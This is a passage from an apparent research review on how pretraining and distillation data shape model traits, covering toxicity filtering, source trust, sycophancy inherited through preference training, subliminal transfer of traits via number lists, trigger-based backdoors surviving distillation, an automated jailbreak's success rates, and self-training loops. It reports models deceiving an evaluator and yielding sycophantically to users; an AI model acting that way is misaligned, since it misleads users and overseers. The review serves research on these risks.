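### Toxic text and the ability to recognise it

The evidence for a benefit comes mostly from toxic text, meaning insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups of people. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. They removed documents that an automatic classifier scored as toxic, using increasingly strict thresholds. They fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing whether it could identify toxic text, so any consistent difference between models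 had to come from pretraining.

Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text, but also made them worse at identifying it. Models trained on data with the least toxic documents removed instead scored best on every identification test. Having less training data can't fully explain the worse identification, because filtering for quality removed even more text in some cases and improved identification. Removing all the books from another dataset also made the model produce less toxic text and identify it less well. Books made up about 7% of that data and contained a lot of strong language.

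In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small Olmo-1B models on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text and deliberately added varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant, raised the 4chan share to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained on each mix twice.

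As the share of 4chan text rose, the models got steadily better at detecting toxicity. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to find signs of toxicity in the models' internal activity. On average, these classifiers were only about one point more accurate with 25% 4chan text than with none, but more parts of the model carried a strong signal.

To explain why this might help, Li and colleagues use the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. Models have more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. For a concept *i* with direction v_i, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

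E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

Each direction has length 1, so an entanglement of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it shares a direction with one of them. In a toy model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. If toxicity shares a direction with informal writing, a correction that suppresses toxicity will also damage informal writing. Adding more toxic examples to the training data could separate the two.

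Steering is one such correction, in which researchers push the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues compared steering with an instruction to be respectful and with two kinds of further training.

| Toxicity of continuations on ToxiGen (0–100), from Li and colleagues | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 | 49.5 |
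| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model without any correction, but less toxic with every correction. Strong steering also made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering harmed its predictions very little and still left it less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. The benefit of steering peaked when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best amount for their own models by experiment.

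They also tried an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It succeeded on about 80% of 200 prompts against both the clean model and the one trained on 4chan. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the other. With so few prompts, that difference could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence about what the model writes than about what others can persuade it to do.

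The results of the two main experiments can be reconciled by looking at how the models were trained. Xing and colleagues' worst results came from models trained only on junk in an extra round of training, followed by general fine-tuning. Li and colleagues mixed bad text with a much larger amount of good text from the beginning, then applied corrections aimed at the specific problem. When Xing and colleagues diluted style junk with 20% better posts, the damage to reasoning disappeared. Bad text seems much less dangerous in a varied mix than on its own, and it may be useful if later training teaches the model how to handle it.

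### How far toxicity resembles persuasion

Toxicity is a reasonable stand-in for the part of persuasion that is visible in the wording. A model trained on many guilt trips, false deadlines and flattering openings should recognise new examples more easily, just as training on insults helps it recognise insults. Filters that remove promotional pages could then weaken this recognition, as toxicity filters weakened the recognition of toxic text.

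The comparison is much weaker for judgement. A reader can usually tell from a post alone that it is abusive, but a fraudulent urgent message from a bank may have the same wording as a genuine one. A model also loses little by avoiding toxic language, but it has to accept some persuasive appeals. Getting better at recognising emotional language could even make it reject a sound appeal for being emotional.

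The tests also measure different things. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested whether a model writes toxic text or can label it, while persuasion concerns how a model reacts to someone else's text. Kanaan and colleagues' models often acted on notices they had already rated as untrustworthy, so getting better at recognizing such text wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

4chan is an easy case because its posts look very different from filtered web text. Model-written persuasion is often polite and well organised, and the detectors that Modzelewski and colleagues tested missed many of the subtler examples. A model may need labels or contrasting examples, and not just more of this text, to learn to separate it from ordinary good prose.

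### Removing knowledge and removing tendencies

Even if exposure to bad text can help, filtering it out worked very well as a safety measure in one case. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models ended up with little of the relevant knowledge and lost no unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training alone.

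O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering out toxic text has worked less well than filtering out precise facts. Precise facts, such as the steps of a laboratory method, appear in few documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily reconstruct the facts. A tendency, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. They present this as speculation and did not test it by filtering a fact and a tendency out of the same dataset.

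Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction between facts and tendencies isn't absolute. Removing text about AI cut the rate of bad choices, such as deceiving an evaluator, from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples cut it to 9%. This is consistent with a weaker version of the suggestion, in which filtering can shift a tendency but less reliably than it removes facts.

Giving in to persuasion is probably a tendency in this sense. A developer who removed all the fundraising letters and sales copy could still end up with a model that is easy to persuade, because users push, plead and flatter in other kinds of text, and because fine-tuning may reward agreement. Filtering could also remove facts that protect a model, such as how a particular investment fraud works. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.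 Similarly, a model that had never read a sales pitch would still have to deal with one when a user pasted it in.

### Learning which sources to believe

Developers could instead keep persuasive documents and help the model learn how much to trust them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed that models can learn something like this without anyone telling them which source is better.

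Their experiment gave famous people meaningless aliases. Some training documents stated who an alias stood for. Each of these began with one of two random strings, which served as source tags. Other documents contained questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always agreed with the statements that had one tag and never with those that had the other. In a second stage, the model read new statements with the same two tags, but no questions or answers to confirm or contradict them. The example below uses invented strings for the tags.

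| | Reliable tag "qwerty" | Unreliable tag "plmokn" |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: statement | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | plmokn abc Socrates |
| First stage: answers elsewhere | xyz was a queen, which fits | abc lived in the UK, which doesn't fit |
| Second stage: new statement | qwerty bgn Darwin | plmokn qwe Curie |
| Later test | More often answers as if bgn were Darwin | Less often answers as if qwe were Curie |

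The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on the first set of statements changed how the model learned from the second. Favouring one tag could not have improved the model's performance in the second stage, where the task was only to predict the statements. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it was stronger in larger models.

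The cause of this effect is unclear. Training may bring the model to a state in which learning a reliably tagged statement changes the weights in the same direction as learning the answers that follow from it. Measurements of the weight changes supported this explanation. The effect also weakened when each training step averaged over more examples, as expected if this explanation is right, but the model also became worse at the whole task.

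The same experiment shows how trust in a source can mislead a model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how well the tags predicted which statements were true. The model relied on whether a statement fitted the answers when the tags were uninformative, but relied more on the tags when they were right 95% of the time. It then absorbed false statements from the usually reliable source more readily than true ones from the usually unreliable source, even though the training data contained evidence against the false statements. People make the same mistake when they trust an expert too much, and a persuader can exploit it by using the expert's name.

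The researchers warn that consistent support from common conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could mislead a model in this way. Model-written persuasive text might do the same if many pages repeat the same claim and so appear to confirm one another.

### Could labels preserve scepticism?

Ordinary pretraining does little to help a model with this kind of learning. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, notes that models read documents in no particular order and usually without any record of where they came from. They have to tell sources apart mainly by style. This is a serious weakness because another model can rewrite a supplement advertisement in the style of an encyclopaedia, which would remove the cue without changing the claim.

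One remedy is to restore information about each document's source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) does this by placing the document's web address before its text. For the last 10% of training, the researchers left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could then steer the model's behaviour. The model had therefore linked addresses to kinds of text, though this doesn't show that it had learned which addresses to believe.

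Li and colleagues also tested labels more directly, using two existing methods that mark pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic and then ask the model for the non-toxic kind. On ToxiGen, this reduced the toxicity of the clean model's output from 41.4 to 22.0 with numerical scores and to 19.0 with labels in words. The methods helped much less on Real Toxicity Prompts, where toxicity fell from 31.2 to 28.3 with numerical scores and to 30.1 with labels in words. Labels can therefore give developers some control over what a model writes, although the benefit may be uneven.

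More recently, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models contradictory documents with sources named in the prompt. The models consistently preferred the more credible source, even when they could decline to answer, but repetition also influenced which claim they accepted. Fine-tuning, combined with a prompt about credibility, taught models to disregard repetition while keeping their preferences between sources. This is encouraging because the web is full of near-identical pages, but the experiments used simple invented conflicts, and the researchers don't know whether the method works in more realistic settings.

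A model may also judge a source correctly and then fail to use that judgement. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a benchmark called Learn2Discern separates this error from misjudging the source. The paper also addresses the problem that a source may deserve trust on one subject but not on another. In its experiments, fictional informants with a record of accurate or inaccurate answers offered natural or spiritual explanations of the same event. A single reliability label can't capture differences between subjects. For example, a charity may be right about the number of people in a famine and still exaggerate what a donation will achieve.

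No published experiment appears to have labelled persuasive documents in pretraining and then tested whether the model became harder to persuade. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' results suggest that the label alone would do little. Their tags were meaningless until other documents showed which statements were wrong, so a label such as "advertisement" would help only if the data also included product tests or court rulings that the model could compare with some of the advertisements' claims. In contrast, Raza and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled false claims that were each paired with a correction.

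The test would also need unlabelled appeals, because fraudsters don't label theirs. A model that had learned only to distrust the word "advertisement" would do well on labelled examples but be no safer in use. False labels, such as a hospital's web address on a scam, would be just as important to include, since the model that learned most from its labels might be the easiest to fool with a forged one.

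## Experiments on traits a student model inherits from its teacher

Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI systems taught models good behaviour by showing it. A model trained on another model's text may also pick up habits that the text doesn't show. If those habits include readiness to agree, a developer could make a model easier to persuade without training it on any persuasive text. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this can happen, though the most direct one didn't test whether the student model could still judge an argument.

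### What the student sees of its teacher

When a student imitates a teacher's reply y to a prompt x, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L = −Σ log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁), summed over the tokens yₙ of the reply

Here p_S is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. The student is trained on the teacher's tokens without the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives.

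A developer who can run the teacher can also show the student the teacher's probability p_T for every token v that could have come next. The loss then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

L = Σ Σ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)], summed over the positions in the reply and over all tokens v

Suppose a user challenges a correct answer, and the teacher has a 70% chance of opening its reply with "No" and a 30% chance of opening with "Sorry". A single sampled reply will probably start with "No" and give no sign that the teacher might well have apologised, whereas the full probabilities include both openings. Sampling hundreds of replies to the same prompt would teach the same thing, but training sets rarely repeat a prompt that often.

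In some of the experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the student writes the text itself, so it receives only probabilities from the teacher. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a hidden bias passing to a student is not very surprising when the student receives full probabilities, but is much more surprising when it receives only sampled text.

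### Sycophancy from neutral replies

The best evidence on readiness to agree comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, August 2026). The study examined Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data and the model versions from each training stage. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then challenged the answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or a statement that an expert considered the answer wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that the model then changed, averaged over the 11 messages.

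The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 changed 12.5% of its answers after fine-tuning and 31.6% after preference training with DPO. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate only slightly, to 33.0%.

Most of the increase came from one part of the preference data. In about half of the roughly 260,000 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Such pairs are meant to let the student learn from the difference in quality between a strong model and a weak one. In most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of 23 models. Training on the Qwen pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the judged pairs alone.

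In the most revealing control, Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, marking the small model's replies as better and the large model's as worse, and the student's rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and the two source models were the same, so the increase must have depended on which model's replies the training favoured. But the student trained on swapped labels was also less accurate on the full set of questions. Its accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it often failed to give a readable answer.

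The effect also appeared in a second model, Tülu-3-8B. Its original preference training, which used judged pairs, had lowered its sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the researchers replaced the replies with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. So preference training doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, and the choice of teachers matters a great deal.

### Predicting the student from its teachers

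Blank and colleagues proposed that a student's sycophancy depends on the ratio between its teachers' rates. Their predictor is

ln(sC / sR)

where sC is the sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen replies and sR that of the model that wrote the rejected ones. If the rates are 60% and 20%, the predictor is ln 3, or about 1.1. Rates of 6% and 2% give the same value, because only the ratio counts. Equal rates give 0, and swapping the 60% and 20% teachers gives −1.1.

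The logarithm comes from the reward that DPO implicitly gives each reply, which depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write that reply than the starting model was. If one teacher wrote all the chosen replies and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the two teachers' probabilities of writing reply y. Training therefore pushes the student towards whatever is more typical of the first teacher than of the second. Using sycophancy rates in place of the probabilities of whole replies is an approximation.

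Across 15 students trained on replies from different pairs of teachers, the predictor accounted for about three quarters of the variation in sycophancy. The table shows some of the pairs, with predictor values calculated from the teachers' measured rates.

| Chosen replies / rejected replies, from Blank and colleagues | Teachers' rates | ln(sC / sR) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | | 12.5% |
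| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B / Qwen3-32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-14B | 13.6% / 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B / OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B / OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |

The predictor was wrong in both directions for the pairing of Qwen3-14B with Qwen3-4B. The larger model was slightly less sycophantic, yet favouring its replies doubled the student's rate, and favouring the smaller model's replies halved it. Perhaps students become more yielding when they learn to write like a more capable model, and the teachers' sycophancy matters less than it seems. The OLMo-2 pairs are evidence against this, because the smaller model was more sycophantic and favouring it produced the more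 sycophantic student, though the difference was only six points. The correlation is real, but relying on the predictor for a single pair of teachers would be risky.

### A trait that no single example shows

Blank and colleagues looked for sycophancy in the preference data and found almost none. Only 4% of the examples had more than one user turn. A search for users correcting a fact turned up 11 cases, and in each, both replies did what the user asked.

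Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, also rated how far each reply endorsed the user's position. About 6% of the chosen replies endorsed it, and the share was slightly higher among the rejected ones. When only one of the two replies endorsed a premise, that reply was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. The labels therefore rewarded accepting true premises and correcting false ones, which is close to what a developer would want, but the student still became more likely to abandon correct answers.

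Removing the examples that seemed responsible didn't work either. The researchers identified them by comparing the change in the model's internal activity after DPO with the difference between the two replies in each pair. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but removing even 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. A separate method for picking out the most sycophantic examples did hardly better than chance. Students trained on its selection were at most three points more sycophantic than students trained on random examples.

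The amount of data mattered more. With 10,000 randomly chosen Qwen pairs, the student's rate was 14.3%, barely above the starting point. It rose to 27.3% with 50,000 pairs and 31.1% with 75,000. Each pair apparently contributes a little, so deleting a small group of bad examples would not remove the effect.

The contrast between chosen and rejected replies seems to matter. Six other training methods that use such a contrast raised the rate at least as much as DPO, to between 32% and 45%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone raised it to 21.3%, an increase less than half the size of DPO's. The study had no matching run on replies from a less sycophantic teacher, so it isn't clear how much of this smaller increase the students inherited from their teachers. Most of the persuasion experiments in earlier sections used ordinary fine-tuning, so the larger effect of contrast-based training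 may not apply to them.

### Giving in and judging badly

None of the 11 challenges gave a reason for changing the answer, and the student could have got a perfect score by ignoring the user. The results show that the student became more willing to give in. They don't show whether it became worse at telling good arguments from bad ones.

There is some sign that the student still knew the answers it gave up. Its accuracy on the full set of questions, measured before any challenge, was 56.3% before DPO and 57.5% after.

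A second version of the test raises doubts about what the student learned. In six further challenges, the user named a wrong answer, for instance by asking "But isn't the answer B?" The student gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so there was almost no room for an increase. Of the two Qwen teachers, Qwen3-0.6B changed 59.1% of its answers, up from 0.6% when the user named no alternative, and Qwen3-32B changed 54.0%. The small model had therefore seemed resistant in the first version mostly because the user had not given it another answer.

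The student may therefore have inherited a narrower trait from Qwen3-32B than general sycophancy. This trait could be a willingness to look for another answer when told the first one is wrong, which is useful when the first one really is wrong. Tan and colleagues' two-way test could show whether the student also corrects more of its own errors. If it does, the change would be mostly response bias.

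### Traits that pass through numbers

The replies in the Olmo data were at least ordinary conversation, in which a trace of the teacher's manner might survive. *Subliminal learning* is the name for a stranger effect, in which a trait passes through data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

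1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without telling it anything about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The number lists contain no examples of the trait, unlike the refusals Sadab and colleagues used to teach a model to keep its money.

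*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) tested whether a student model inherits sycophancy from its teacher. One copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was fine-tuned to agree with users' false statements, and another was fine-tuned to correct them. The sycophantic copy, as teacher, then produced lists of random numbers, and the corrective copy, as student, trained on between 100 and 8,000 of them. Control students trained on lists from the original GPT-2 instead. After training on 250 of the teacher's lists, the student gave sycophantic responses about 94% of the time, up more than 50 percentage points.

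This result suggests that readiness to agree can pass through neutral text, but it needs repeating with a larger model and with people checking the responses. The experiment identified sycophantic responses with a program that measures how similar two sentences are, and such programs can easily confuse agreement with disagreement when the wording is close. GPT-2 is also a weak model, and training it on number lists lowered reasoning scores by about 25% in all the students, including the controls. A small model damaged in this way might well repeat a user's claim because it can't do much else.

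### Does the effect depend on the fine-tuning method?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap and popular way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) · BA

B and A are narrow matrices, and α scales the correction. The rank r is the dimension B and A share, and it limits how complicated the correction can be.

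In experiments mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers trained a low-rank correction to the student's weights, and the student inherited the teacher's traits most strongly at intermediate ranks. A love of cats passed best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

The inherited preference also depended on the wording of the prompt. Without training, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it named them 50.4% of the time when given the same standing instruction as in training, a short statement that the model was Qwen. With an empty instruction, it named them only 12.9% of the time. In the cat and eagle experiments, switching on the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect. A trait that disappears when the prompt changes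 is less worrying than one that affects everything a model does, although a deployed assistant often runs with the same instruction every time.

Tang, Anand and Paulo's experiments show that a student can inherit a trait without LoRA. They trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model with no assistant training, and the student still picked up the teacher's favourite animal from numbers the teacher generated. Nief and colleagues' result may differ because of the model or settings such as the learning rate. Failing to find the effect under one set of conditions doesn't show that full fine-tuning prevents it.

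The researchers also tested whether the teacher and student have to be copies of the same model. Each student had a matching control, trained on numbers from a model without the preference. When the Pythia teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, only 19% did, typically by less than one point. The effect can cross between different models, but it is usually tiny when the student is trained on numbers. Some of the largest effects between models also required so much training that the student's general command of language suffered.

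Training on the teacher's full probabilities passed on traits more reliably. In 26 of 30 pairings of different models, a student picked up its teacher's preference for bears by training only on the teacher's probabilities for text the student had written, even though the researchers had screened that text for bear-related words. This happened partly because the teacher gave words related to its favourite animal slightly more probability in many contexts, and the student was trained to match those probabilities. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, the effect shrank sharply but didn't always vanish. An agreeable teacher might similarly give "you're right" slightly more probability in replies that never contain the phrase.

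The researchers replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random one, drawing each number as often as the teacher had started a list with it. This removed any pattern in the order, but 40% to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Some of the signal can therefore lie in how often the teacher uses each number, and word frequencies could presumably carry a signal in prose in the same way.

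The ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up developed at different times during pretraining. One intermediate version of Pythia passed on preferences fairly well but was poor at picking them up. So a developer who trains a model on text from its own copy and finds no inherited traits can't assume that the same text is safe for another model.

### Which traits survive distillation

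Preferences for animals are easy to measure, but they aren't much like readiness to comply. Two papers from October 2026 examined traits that matter more in practice.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people if this helped it reach its goal, and another copy to avoid that risk. Both copies and the ordinary model then answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals, and used them to train three student models from other model lines.

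In the test, each student played a manager who must choose between reaching a goal and avoiding a harm. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher chose more cautiously than students of the harm-accepting one. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm to people in 58.7% of cases when taught by the harm-avoiding teacher and 31.0% when taught by the harm-accepting one. For Granite-4.1-8B, a model from IBM, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. The effect was weaker when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model, and it was nearly absent in one student.

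The test also includes cases in which the action would damage only property, so going ahead is reasonable. With both kinds of case, we can calculate d′, which measures how well the student tells them apart, and c, which measures its general readiness to act.

| Student, from Tang and Yen | Avoided harm to people | Went ahead when only property was at risk | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary teacher | 45.6% | 89.4% | 1.13 | −0.68 |
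| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | 31.0% | 95.3% | 1.18 | −1.08 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, ordinary teacher | 44.7% | 86.2% | 0.96 | −0.61 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher | 28.1% | 92.7% | 0.87 | −1.02 |

The harm-accepting teacher moved its students' c by about 0.4 towards going ahead and hardly changed their d′, which means the students became readier to act in general but could tell the two kinds of case apart about as well as before. Nobody has made the same calculation for inherited sycophancy, but a student that inherited readiness to agree without any loss of judgement would show the same pattern.

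The inherited attitude was also fairly specific. The students' willingness to carry out openly harmful requests didn't consistently follow their teachers' attitudes, so a developer who checked only whether the students refused such requests could have missed the change.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two traits. They trained some teachers on benchmark questions, which raised their scores. They gave others a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a trigger, such as a particular number or a set of common words. They then trained students on number lists or ordinary questions and answers, using either text sampled from the teacher or the teacher's probabilities.

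Knowledge of the benchmarks passed to students in all four combinations, though not to every student. The evidence from sampled numbers is uneven. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a small Qwen student scored 29.8% after learning from a benchmark-trained teacher and 28.3% after learning from an ordinary one, a gap of about three questions. On ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, the scores were 56.3% and 47.4%, a much more convincing gap.

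Training on text sampled from the teacher hardly passed on the backdoor. Students refused 1.7% of requests containing a trigger, compared with 2.2% before training, even though the teachers refused nearly all of them. When students were trained instead on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary questions and answers, the most affected student refused 85.5%. Its trigger consisted of words that were common in the training text, so its training data may have included shifts in the teacher's probabilities when parts of the trigger appeared. Mansurov and colleagues ran most of these experiments only once, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

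They suggest that a broad trait affects many of a teacher's choices, while a backdoor affects them only when triggered. If so, a general readiness to agree should pass to a student more easily than a specific weakness, such as trusting anyone who claims to be a doctor. Passing on that weakness might require training text in which people make that claim.

### What a filter would miss

Removing text that looks emotional or manipulative from the training data would do little to stop traits carried by neutral text. Such a filter would have removed almost none of the Olmo preference data or of Tang and Yen's correct answers to science questions. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers transferred positive feelings about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between different model families through text that looked normal.

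Tang and Yen tried less obvious ways to clean the data. They marked the places where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, about 2% of all tokens, and left these out of the loss. Compared with leaving out the same number of random tokens, this closed 64% of the gap between the two teachers' students in Granite but only 28% in Qwen2.5-7B. The marked words were ordinary, such as "how" and "rather", and a word that indicated one teacher in one sentence might not indicate either in the next. Having another model paraphrase every answer didn't remove the gap.

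Further preference training for safety raised the share of cases in which the Qwen2.5-7B student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm from 31.0% to 39.3%. The student of the ordinary teacher also improved, from 45.6% to 52.1%, so the gap between the two students was nearly as wide as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on safety examples lowered both students' rates to about 3%.

Choosing teachers carefully is probably easier than filtering their text afterward. Blank and colleagues recommend taking chosen and rejected replies from models with similar levels of sycophancy, which could mean having a judge select from a large pool. A developer would also have to measure the student, because the predictor was wrong about some pairs. Filtering would still be worthwhile for removing what is explicit in persuasive text, such as claims or a habit of never declining, but it can't guarantee that the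 student is no more agreeable than before.

Inherited traits also complicate any test of whether persuasive text makes models easier to persuade. If an agreeable model writes the text, its students might become more agreeable whatever the text is about. The control group would therefore need to train on neutral text written by the same model. Repeating the experiment with a less agreeable teacher would show how much the choice of teacher matters.

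## Repeated training on a model's own output

Distillation can pass a trait from teacher to student in one round, but developers can repeat the process. A model writes text, a judge (often another model) picks the best of it, and the next model trains on the selection and writes the next batch. If the judges even slightly favor persuasive prose, each round could add a little more of it. The total increase depends on how strongly the judges favor it and how much human text goes into each round.

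### Copying errors and selection

Most research on this loop concerns model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in performance as successive models train on more and more generated data. Collapse can happen without a judge. Suppose one training document in a thousand is a careful rebuttal of a popular scam. If a model has learned this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them is such a rebuttal. In that case, the successor has no example to learn from, and later rounds can't bring the rebuttals back. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which errors first accumulated and rare content later disappeared permanently.

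Plain resampling could therefore harm a model's judgement by removing unusual arguments and rebuttals. But there is no reason to expect it to increase the share of persuasive text. If a tenth of the documents are persuasive, the next batch is as likely to contain slightly fewer as slightly more.

A judge pushes in one direction. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any real system. Let p be the share of persuasive documents in a batch, and suppose the judge is w times as likely to keep a persuasive document as any other. Among the documents that the judge keeps, the persuasive share is

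p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

A w of 1.5 could mean that the judge keeps 60% of persuasive documents and 40% of the rest. If each new model reproduces the share it was trained on, the ratio of persuasive to other documents grows by half every round. It starts at 1 to 9, then becomes 1.5 to 9, then 2.25 to 9. The table shows the persuasive share for w = 1.5, with different amounts of the original mix added back each round.

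| Round (illustration, w = 1.5) | No original text | One tenth original text | Half original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 12% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 15% |
| 4 | 36% | 30% | 15% |
| 5 | 46% | 36% | 16% |
| Long run | 100% | 74% | 16% |

The last two columns differ so much because they fall on either side of a threshold. While persuasive text is rare, selection multiplies its share by roughly w times the fraction of the data that comes from the judge, so the share can grow through selection alone only if that factor is above 1. With half the data from the judge, the factor is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and persuasive text would die out if the original mix didn't keep supplying some. With nine tenths from the judge, the factor is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and the share grows until persuasive text is no longer rare.

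Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a more general version. They had image generators in mind, such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures and lets the user pick one. Each item x has a reward r(x), and the judge picks one of K candidates with a probability proportional to e^r. When K is very large, the next model's distribution is

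pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the current model's output)

With only two kinds of document, whose values of e^r differ by a factor of w, this becomes the simpler formula above. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, without fresh data, the output eventually contains only the kind of content that the judge rates highest. They also showed that this happens more slowly when the judge has fewer candidates to choose from. If the judge in the illustration chose between two documents at a time, the persuasive share would reach 22% after five rounds instead of 46%.

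Their formula also connects the loop to preference training, the older form of which includes a penalty, with strength β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the large-K case, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of preference training with β = 1/t. Developers who only train a model to imitate selected text are therefore still training it on the judge's preferences, and each additional round weakens the equivalent penalty.

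The selection model describes the share of persuasive text, not resistance to persuasion. In Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiments, training data full of persuasive text made language models harder or easier to persuade depending on which replies the training favoured. A rise in the share from 10% to 46% could therefore accompany either result. The selection model also keeps w fixed, but w might rise or fall if developers use each new language model as the next judge.

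### Whether such a judge exists

The best evidence that judges have a consistent taste comes from studying model-written text in general. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave five models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item to recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For products, the writing models worked from a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description, so both descriptions were based on much the same facts. The researchers showed each pair in both orders.

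Models might simply write better descriptions, so the researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose without knowing who had written what.

| Share choosing the item with the model-written description, from Laurito and colleagues | People, GPT-4's text | Models, GPT-4's text | People, GPT-3.5's text | Models, GPT-3.5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
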